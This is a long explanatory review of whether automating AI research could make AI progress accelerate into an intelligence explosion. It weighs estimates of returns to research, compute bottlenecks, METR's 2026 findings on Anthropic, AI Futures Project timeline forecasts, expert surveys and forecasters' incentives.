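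Whether broad abilities speed up too depends on how much they gain from each improvement in efficiency. In the example with r = 1.5, efficiency grows 26% faster after each doubling. Suppose the benefit to legal work from a given percentage gain in efficiency halves with each doubling, because AI has run out of informative legal data. Progress in law would then slow by 37% with each doubling (1.26 × 0.5 = 0.63), even as AI research accelerates.

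Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. They expect it to include other work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and much of programming, which fits AI's successes so far. AI could then solve famous mathematical problems while progress in messier fields remains slow. By most definitions this would not be superintelligence.

However, a narrow acceleration could suddenly become broad. AI systems working only to improve benchmark scores could discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use. These are among the main abilities that current systems lack for work in other professions, so either discovery could speed up progress there too. The likelihood of this depends on whether AI can make major conceptual advances as well as many small improvements, and Cunningham and colleagues doubt that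 it will be equally good at both.

### Temporary spurts

Acceleration can also end if AI is very good at improving one part of AI research but useless at another. Cunningham and colleagues model this with two algorithms whose costs are summed, only one of which AI can improve.

Suppose training a model costs 100 units, and AI can reduce 96 of them but not the other 4. Suppose also that AI repeatedly halves the part it can reduce. The first halving takes six months, and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before.

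| Halving | Time taken | Total cost afterwards | Growth in overall efficiency per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 52 | 12% |
| 2nd | 4.5 months | 28 | 15% |
| 3rd | 3.4 months | 16 | 18% |
| 4th | 2.5 months | 10 | 20% |
| 5th | 1.9 months | 7 | 21% |
| 6th | 1.4 months | 5.5 | 18% |
| 7th | 1.1 months | 4.8 | 15% |
| 8th | 0.8 months | 4.4 | 11% |

Growth rises for the first year and a half, and an observer could easily conclude that an intelligence explosion had begun. About three months later, growth has fallen below its original rate, because nearly all of the remaining cost is in the part that AI can't improve. The total cost can never fall below 4. A real spurt would probably end sooner, because AI that had stopped getting much better would also stop speeding up the research.

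Some algorithms also have little room to improve. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its full capacity, no improvement can more than double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where ideas are cheap to test, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with the basic design of models, where a proper test is expensive. It would therefore be useful to know which kinds of algorithm are improving, because a rapid fall in running costs alone would be weaker evidence of a lasting acceleration than gains across the whole process.

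Even if r is below 1 and acceleration can't sustain itself, automating research could cause a different kind of spurt, with several years of extremely rapid progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's computing power could support the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as current systems. If the switch to AI researchers made progress ten times faster overnight, and r was only 0.7, the first doubling in the earlier example would take 18 days instead of six months, and all ten would take less than three years instead of 27. Progress would look like an explosion to everyone outside the company, even though it would be slowing down the whole time.

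### Better chips and more money

So far, computing power has stayed fixed. If AI also leads to more and better chips, progress can accelerate even when software research alone would slow down. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* describes three loops and gives rough odds that each would be enough to sustain accelerating progress by itself:

| Loop | What AI improves | Odds |
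|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms and training methods | About 50% |
| Chip technology | The design and quality of chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips that factories make | About 80% |

These odds are the research group's judgement, not measurements. They are highest for chip production, perhaps because building a second identical factory requires no new ideas. In a review of economic models, Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production would dramatically raise economic growth by itself, whereas automating research might not.

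In another loop, more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power and data to make AI even more capable. This already happens inside AI companies, even though AI's effect on the whole economy is still small.

Several weak feedback loops can together make progress accelerate. In one version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, this happens if the strengths of three channels add up to more than 1: the software loop, spending on data and on computing power for training, and spending on computing power for research. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade by itself, but if the two spending channels add 0.2 each, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates.

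Davidson and colleagues analyse such combinations in general, including how research in one sector affects productivity in another. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. By Ord's argument, a literal singularity would also require the generation time to approach zero, so the simulation is better read as evidence that modest automation outside software could matter a great deal.

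These loops are also slow. New chip factories take years to build, and Cunningham and colleagues note that the economy might not grow fast enough to fund ever larger investments. Better chips and higher revenue would probably add little in the first months of a software-driven acceleration. They would matter more if the software loop were slightly too weak to sustain the acceleration alone, because they could restart it years after it seemed to fade.

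## Is AI research now close to accelerating itself?

Based on the published figures, AI does not yet seem to contribute enough to AI research to sustain an acceleration by itself. But the margin is small, and changing just one input to another plausible value would reverse that conclusion.

### Estimates of r

The main estimates of r, the returns to research effort, come from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an Epoch AI newsletter that covers computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report that its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above 1, the value at which fully automated research would begin to accelerate.

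These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval for language models, which have the highest central estimate, is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, and both include values at which progress would fade.

To estimate r, researchers need to know how fast research effort and efficiency have grown. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting published papers in each field, which leaves out effort from neighbouring fields. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", which owe much to computer vision. For efficiency, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume steady progress.

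They also tried a second measure of effort, which combines OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. If growth is steady,

r = growth of efficiency / [s × growth of computing power + (1 − s) × growth of staff],

where s is the share of research spending that goes on computing power, about two thirds. Efficiency roughly tripled each year, computing power grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85, which gives an r of about 0.96. So for language models, counting papers gives an r of about 1.9, but counting OpenAI's resources gives slightly less than 1.

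The second estimate of r may be too low, because it ignores academic research that OpenAI drew on. Academic resources have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r. But both estimates are too high if some of the progress came from buying more chips.

Tadepalli estimates separate returns for efficiency and capability, both of which must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating in his model. He gets 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he combines the growth of METR's time horizons with data on how long tasks take people, and gets 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Progress accelerates indefinitely in 49% of his simulations. The model leaves out any shortage of computing power for training and experiments, so this figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion.

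### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work out what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would mean if AI did all of the research. They average the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The calculation then runs:

1. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.
2. Growth becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine.
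3. Efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months, so nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The 17 months begin only once AI does all of the research. The calculation assumes that progress starts at today's pace, which may be too cautious, since a company could suddenly have millions of AI researchers. But it is probably too optimistic in assuming that computing power and data never hold the research back.

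A bigger problem is the λ value of 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Even if researchers never duplicated each other's work, λ would be 1 and progress would be only twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They hope that r is still about right, because the data constrain the ratio of λ to β better than either number alone. But if r stays at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months with λ at 1, and about 44 months with λ at 0.5. So even a perfect estimate of r would leave the speed of an intelligence explosion very uncertain.

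### The 15% threshold

AI does not yet do all of the research, so these estimates don't show whether its present contribution is large enough. Cunningham and colleagues try to work this out. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in the simplest version of their model, is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

return to research × response of research effort to AI ability × response of AI ability to efficiency > 1.

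The return to research is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of effort. One estimate puts both at threefold a year, which gives a return of 1. The effort figure is based on growth in staff and in computing power for experiments. The estimate includes no data on how much companies spend on running AI systems as researchers, and assumes that this is still a small part of the total.

They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Across models, the score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold, or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as extra compute does, so a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency also adds about 6.5 points.

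They have almost no evidence on how research effort responds to AI ability, so they calculate how large the response would have to be. The answer is 1 / (1 × 6.5), or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

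With a return of 1, doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency, which adds about 4.5 ECI points. The loop sustains itself only if that gain is enough to double research effort again.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with experience since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in the documentation for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, that its staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude.

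A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so productivity doubled every eight points. To reach the threshold, it needed to double every 4.5 points, a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

### How easily the answer changes

The 15% depends heavily on the return to research, and published estimates of efficiency growth differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which estimates that better algorithms in the main stage of training raise efficiency 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. They also cite Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), which estimates a tenfold yearly gain across the whole development process.

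The thresholds below come from putting each estimate into their formula and leaving everything else unchanged:

| Source of the estimate | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | 15% |
| Ho and Whitfill, lowest central estimate | 1.2 | 13% |
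| Ho and Whitfill, highest central estimate | 1.9 | 8% |
| Ho | 2.1 | 7% |

With a return of 1.9, the threshold is about 8%, which is below the 9% that the fourfold gain implies. By the same calculation, AI research would then already be accelerating itself. The answer changes at a return of about 1.8.

However, it is risky to combine the 1.9 from one study with the 9% from the other. The 1.9 comes from counting published papers, whereas Cunningham and colleagues count leading companies' staff and computing power, and these measures can grow at quite different rates, as the OpenAI figures show. Ho's tenfold estimate is harder to dismiss because it changes only the growth of efficiency and keeps Cunningham and colleagues' measure of effort.

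However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If this use is now a large part of research effort, total effort is growing much faster than threefold a year. The return would then be lower and the threshold higher, unless efficiency has also been improving faster.

### Is the fourfold gain real?

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. The staff estimated it themselves, and people find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI. They may also count work they would never have bothered to do by hand. METR's survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over 16 ECI points, that would be a gain of about 2% to 4% per point.

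Even if the staff are right about their own work, research also needs experiments. Suppose people's work accounts for a third of research effort and computing power for the rest, in line with Ho and Whitfill's estimate of OpenAI's spending. If extra work can partly make up for a lack of experiments, quadrupling the staff's work raises total effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That works out to only 3% per ECI point. At that rate, the return to research would have to be above 5 for the loop to sustain itself.

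Measures of output can also mislead. Anthropic reports that the lines of code its engineers merge each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. That is twice the gain its staff reported, which suggests that many of the extra lines contribute little. AI may write longer code than a person would, and engineers may use it to build tools they could do without.

Given these objections, the true average is probably well below 9%. But gains may have grown over the 16 points, and whether the loop sustains itself now depends on the latest ones. Suppose productivity rose by only 20% over the first eight points, then from 1.2 to 4 times its original level over the next eight. The average would still be 9%, but productivity would have doubled every 4.6 points in the second half, which is almost exactly the threshold.

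There are signs that newer models help more with AI research. The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, its 2025 models did better half the time and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. Neither comparison measures productivity, but both increases are hard to explain if the latest models help no more than earlier ones did. Chan and colleagues also say that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't separate evidence.

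The best evidence against a rapid acceleration comes from a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train fastest. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but had nearly stopped making progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and the returns to spending on their work fell much more slowly.

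If this is typical, a company can't get much more research by running more copies of the same AI, because all of them find the same easy improvements. But the agents' results come from a single run, and better models may find harder improvements. The experiment also measured how much agents could achieve alone, so it is weak evidence of how much they help the researchers who direct them.

### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

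The estimates of r matter much less if AI researchers soon run out of computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can make up for a lack of it. (Whitfill also co-wrote the studies with Ho and with Cunningham, so the three are not independent.)

The estimate is based on figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to staff. When staff became 1% more expensive relative to computing power, the companies used about 2.58% more computing power per employee. This number is called the elasticity of substitution. A value above 1 means that companies can fairly easily replace one input with the other.

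But models also grew enormously over those years. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest model, experiments became more expensive even as computing power became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power. People usually spend more on something whose price is rising only when they can't do without it. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

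The two results lead to opposite conclusions about an intelligence explosion:

| Elasticity of substitution | Effect on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | None, so they stay between 1.2 and 1.9 |
| Exactly 1 | They fall to about a third, between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Below 1 | They no longer matter, and progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find |

The middle row is Ho and Whitfill's own calculation, which assumes that computing power accounts for two thirds of research spending. Even under this moderate assumption, every central estimate is below 1.

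The data are too weak to choose between the rows. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that experiments that year used about nine times as much computing power as final training runs.

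If the ratio were always wrong by the same factor, the error would cancel out of the calculation, but the ratio may have changed over time. By holding it constant, Whitfill and Wu also held constant the number of large experiments that each company could run, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, when they calculated the price of computing power in another way.

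The size of the smallest useful experiment matters most. If a test at a thousandth of full size is always good enough, companies can run a thousand times as many experiments, but that number still doesn't grow as their AI improves. This limit on experiments goes away only if researchers keep getting better at learning from small ones, and nobody has measured whether AI would keep getting better at this.

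Gundlach and colleagues' results also suggest that some of the measured progress depends on building ever larger models. The 42% threshold is probably too high for a leading company, whose existing chips can train very large models. But 15% may be too low if the supply of chips stops growing.

### What companies would have to publish

In Tadepalli's model, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. When the simulations are ranked by this rate, progress accelerates in none of the slowest fifth and in 85% of the fastest fifth.

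Companies could supply much of what is missing. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that they think companies could safely share, of which these matter most here:

| Unknown | What companies could publish |
|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | The computing power used to train each model since 2024, including the later stages of training |
| Growth of research effort | Yearly research spending, divided between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, with the prices paid |
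| Whether progress depends on scale | Efficiency gains for models of several sizes |
| AI's contribution to research | The share of technical advances that AI produced, and its results on real training problems |

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reports compulsory. Existing reporting laws either don't properly cover the use of AI inside the companies or don't specify which figures to report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but each chooses its own, which makes them hard to compare.

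Some questions need experiments. A company could randomly assign teams different models and measure how much research each team completes, which would show directly how much an extra ECI point adds to research output. It could also vary each team's number of researchers and computing power. This would be expensive, but using AI agents in place of some of the people would cost less.

The easiest way to estimate how much a shortage of chips would limit AI researchers is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If they expected 10% more progress from doubling either one but 100% from doubling both, more AI researchers would be of little use without more chips. If they expected 80% from doubling the researchers alone, a shortage of chips would be a much smaller obstacle. Managers can be wrong about this, but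 they have often seen experiments delayed by a lack of chips and chips left idle because nobody had a good experiment to run.

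## How do forecasts of superintelligence depend on assumptions about self-improvement?

A forecast of superintelligence combines the date when AI reaches expert level with the time it then takes to reach superintelligence. AI's help with research brings that date forward and shortens the time that follows. The second effect is far larger, because AI can do only some of the research before it reaches expert level and could do nearly all of it afterwards.

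Suppose that at today's pace expert-level AI would take four years and superintelligence another eight. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast until expert level and 10 times as fast afterwards, the four years shrink to about 28 months and the eight years to about 10 months. A forecaster who expects this speedup and one who expects none would differ by less than two years on when expert-level AI arrives, but by more than seven on how long superintelligence takes after that.

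### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project models both parts. The main variable in its forecast is effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The project estimates when effective compute will be high enough to reach each milestone. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

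The difficulty is deciding how much effective compute that takes. The group originally extrapolated METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, to a guess at what a company with an Automated Coder would earn. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. If U is that speed-up, they assume in the simplest version that U − 1 doubles at a steady rate, so

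months to go = doubling time × log₂[(U at Automated Coder − 1) / (U today − 1)].

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, put today's speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up at Automated Coder at 20. That gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months from August 2026. The other rows below change one input at a time to another value that the forecasters mention:

| Inputs | Months to go | Automated Coder |
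|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Speed-up of 32 at Automated Coder | 25 | September 2028 |
| Speed-up of only 1.04 today | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The doubling time comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of their own speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, these estimates mean that U − 1 doubled every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the latest model, Mythos Preview, was ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought the doubling was slower. The most important inputs to this precise formula are therefore judgements about employees' self-reports.

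In the full model, AI that is better at research also makes effective compute grow faster, so the next milestone arrives sooner. Faster coding can't sustain this for long if the number of experiments stays the same, so research taste becomes more important. Lifland estimates a top researcher gets about four times as much progress from the same experiments as a median one, so AI with excellent taste could speed up research without more chips. Kokotajlo assumes AI's taste improves about 30% faster than Lifland assumes.

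In August the group also weakened the feedback in one respect. In earlier versions of the model, a discovery sped up research immediately, but in the new version a company must first train an AI model that uses it. This change made very fast transitions from the Automated Coder to superintelligence less likely. Halstead went further by imposing a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts in virtually every field in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for unforeseen delays.

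### What changed in November

On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, where four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that they plotted test scores for every model Anthropic had built, including three unreleased models better than any the public had seen. From about October 2025, scores rose roughly twice as fast. METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast as before, though it could be 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI. It ruled out growth in training compute as the main cause.

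Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it. The company said the material was proprietary and could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's access also depends on Anthropic's cooperation.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. All of them now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches a company's top researcher, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They used several methods:

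| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how far AI automates its research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson of Forethought, assuming software can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
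| Keep only the full model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

Nearly all of these methods depend on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The February date also rests on only a few unusually fast simulations, because the original model made a 1.7-fold acceleration so unlikely that most simulations had to be discarded to match it. When the forecasters also required an acceleration of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the date moved later.

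The first and last rows roughly show how much the date depends on feedback. Without further acceleration, the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives five to seven months later, partly because the full model has a higher estimate of AI's present research taste. Removing the help that AI already gives would matter more. If progress at 1.7 times the normal pace reaches the milestone in ten months, in September 2027, progress at the normal pace would take 17 months and reach it in April 2028. These assumptions therefore put the milestone less than two years away even with no help from AI.

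Others who took the METR report seriously were more cautious. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Before the report, Chan and colleagues cited tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

### From AI research to everything else

The AI Futures Project estimates a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts in virtually every field before 2028. This is the project's last milestone before superintelligence. Mother Jones reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR said some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

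These forecasts depend on the feedback improving AI's abilities far beyond AI research, and METR's report contains no evidence that it will. Tadepalli (2026) makes this objection in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, although he largely accepts METR's findings. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually argue that AI will lack data in other fields. Faster AI research at Anthropic doesn't show whether they are right. The AI Futures Project's model largely assumes that they are wrong, because it treats the step from the best AI researcher to the best expert in everything as another milestone of AI research.

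In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden estimated how much better software alone would speed up AI progress once AI had automated AI research. They gave about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. Their estimate depends on the initial speed-up from automation, on r, and on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit.

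Given these odds, how quickly AI would go from expert level to superintelligence depends on how far apart the two are. If the distance equals three years of progress at the recent rate, AI would probably cover it in less than a year. If it equals ten years of progress, software improvements alone are unlikely to cover it that quickly, though new chips would add some progress. Nobody has measured this distance, and definitions of superintelligence differ too much for it to have a single value.

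### If progress depends on computing power

Tadepalli also suspects that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out only the computing power used for training as a cause. If he is right, progress could slow when companies start buying chips more slowly, even if their AI keeps improving.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out the extreme case, in which extra researchers, human or artificial, make no difference. They take Charles Jones's equation and replace the number of researchers with E, the computing power available for experiments:

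dA/dt ∝ E^λ × A^(1−β)

If E grows steadily, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Faster growth than that can't last, because ideas would get harder to find more quickly than experiments multiplied. Suppose computing power for training and for experiments both grow at a rate g. Then

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g,

where γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute. As long as γ, λ and β stay the same, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, so it would then double only every 14.

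The researchers used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. Models in each family had similar training methods but used different amounts of computing power. A single value of γ explained about 91% of the variation in time horizons within the families, or 95% after a correction for the amount of training data. But the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models, and if that continued, even these forecasts would be too early. The test also covered only two families, and the researchers don't consider it decisive.

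They then used OpenAI's projections of its computing budget, in which growth continues at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. In the resulting forecast, AI that completes month-long software tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend suggests.

A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones. Suppose growth halves at the start of 2028. A milestone that was due at the start of 2029 would arrive in 2030, and one due in 2034 would arrive in 2040. If AI reached expert level just as the slowdown began, and superintelligence had been due six years later, the gap would stretch to 12 years. AI could therefore stay near expert level for a long time even if there were no limit on intelligence, simply because companies ran short of money for chips before AI became good enough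 to keep improving without more of them.

Whitfill and colleagues say their result does not apply if AI researchers can sustain an intelligence explosion through software. Their data end in 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR found. If progress depends on researchers as well as experiments, continued growth in the number of researchers would reduce the slowdown.

An earlier METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted that limits on computing power would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. In its simplest extrapolation, OpenAI's o1 model had a horizon of 39 minutes and so needed eight doublings to reach a month of work. At 218 days per doubling, this takes 4.8 years from o1's release, until late 2029. Doubling the starting horizon would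 bring that date forward by only 218 days, but halving the doubling time would bring it forward by 2.4 years.

### What the surveys asked

Surveys of experts give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, before the METR report. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The institute's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the date by years.

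The wording of a survey question can affect forecasts more than respondents' knowledge of AI does. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and they gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and they gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

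In a 2022 survey with 738 respondents, AI Impacts asked how likely it was, assuming human-level machines exist at some point, that AI "vastly better than humans at all professions" would exist within two years after that, and within 30. The median answers were 10% and 60%. The question counted AI that was either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so a million inexpensive AI systems at the level of human experts might qualify.

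These answers had changed little in a decade. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked a similar question in 2012 and 2013 about machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". Their 170 respondents gave a median probability of 10% that it would exist within two years of human-level AI, and 75% that it would exist within 30 years. In both surveys, most researchers thought superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI, but very few expected it almost at once.

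### How researchers explain their views

Interviews give a better idea of why people disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Many had already written about the subject or were personally recommended, so the results are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is.

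Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI gets very good at coding and then gradually takes over AI research. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But in 16 interviews, participants gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them expected AI to produce ideas easily but have difficulty telling good ones from bad.

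Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often thought it needed conceptual breakthroughs. Company researchers may be more confident because they have seen better evidence, and several had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Companies may also attract people who already believe in rapid progress. Academics face social pressures too. One participant said that raising the subject at a university risked ridicule, and another said that criticism was a way of showing expertise.

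Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected that if AI could do AI research, companies would keep it for internal use. That would make forecasts harder for outsiders to check. METR's case for an acceleration at Anthropic depends partly on three models that the public can't use.

### Who has been wrong, and who benefits

Company leaders who give early dates have money at stake. Sceptical participants told Field and colleagues that AI companies have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, describes such AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that the prediction probably won't come true, though it gives the company some credit for making a prediction that can be proved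 wrong.

Independent forecasters have different incentives. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, according to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*. OpenAI later let him keep the shares. But he led the writing of *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2027, so his reputation depends partly on early dates. In August, he and his co-authors admitted they might have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

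The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved a lot. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. By November, they thought AI's contribution to AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. Progress can be behind on one measure and ahead on the other because they track different things. Still, a single year of data has supported both later and earlier dates.

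Several well-informed people underestimated progress in 2026. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This is a reason to distrust forecasts that assume almost no feedback from self-improvement, but it doesn't show that the fastest forecasts are right.

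The best evidence against the fastest forecasts comes from how AI performs in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares these forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would suggest. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable figures, so he can't rule out that Anthropic was accelerating. His comparison still suggests that test scores, including those METR relied on, can improve much faster than AI's usefulness in messy work.

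### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | What it predicts | Assumption about feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AI that greatly surpasses every human in most professions, once human-level AI exists | Each respondent's own | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | AI vastly better than humans at all professions, once human-level AI exists | Each respondent's own | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
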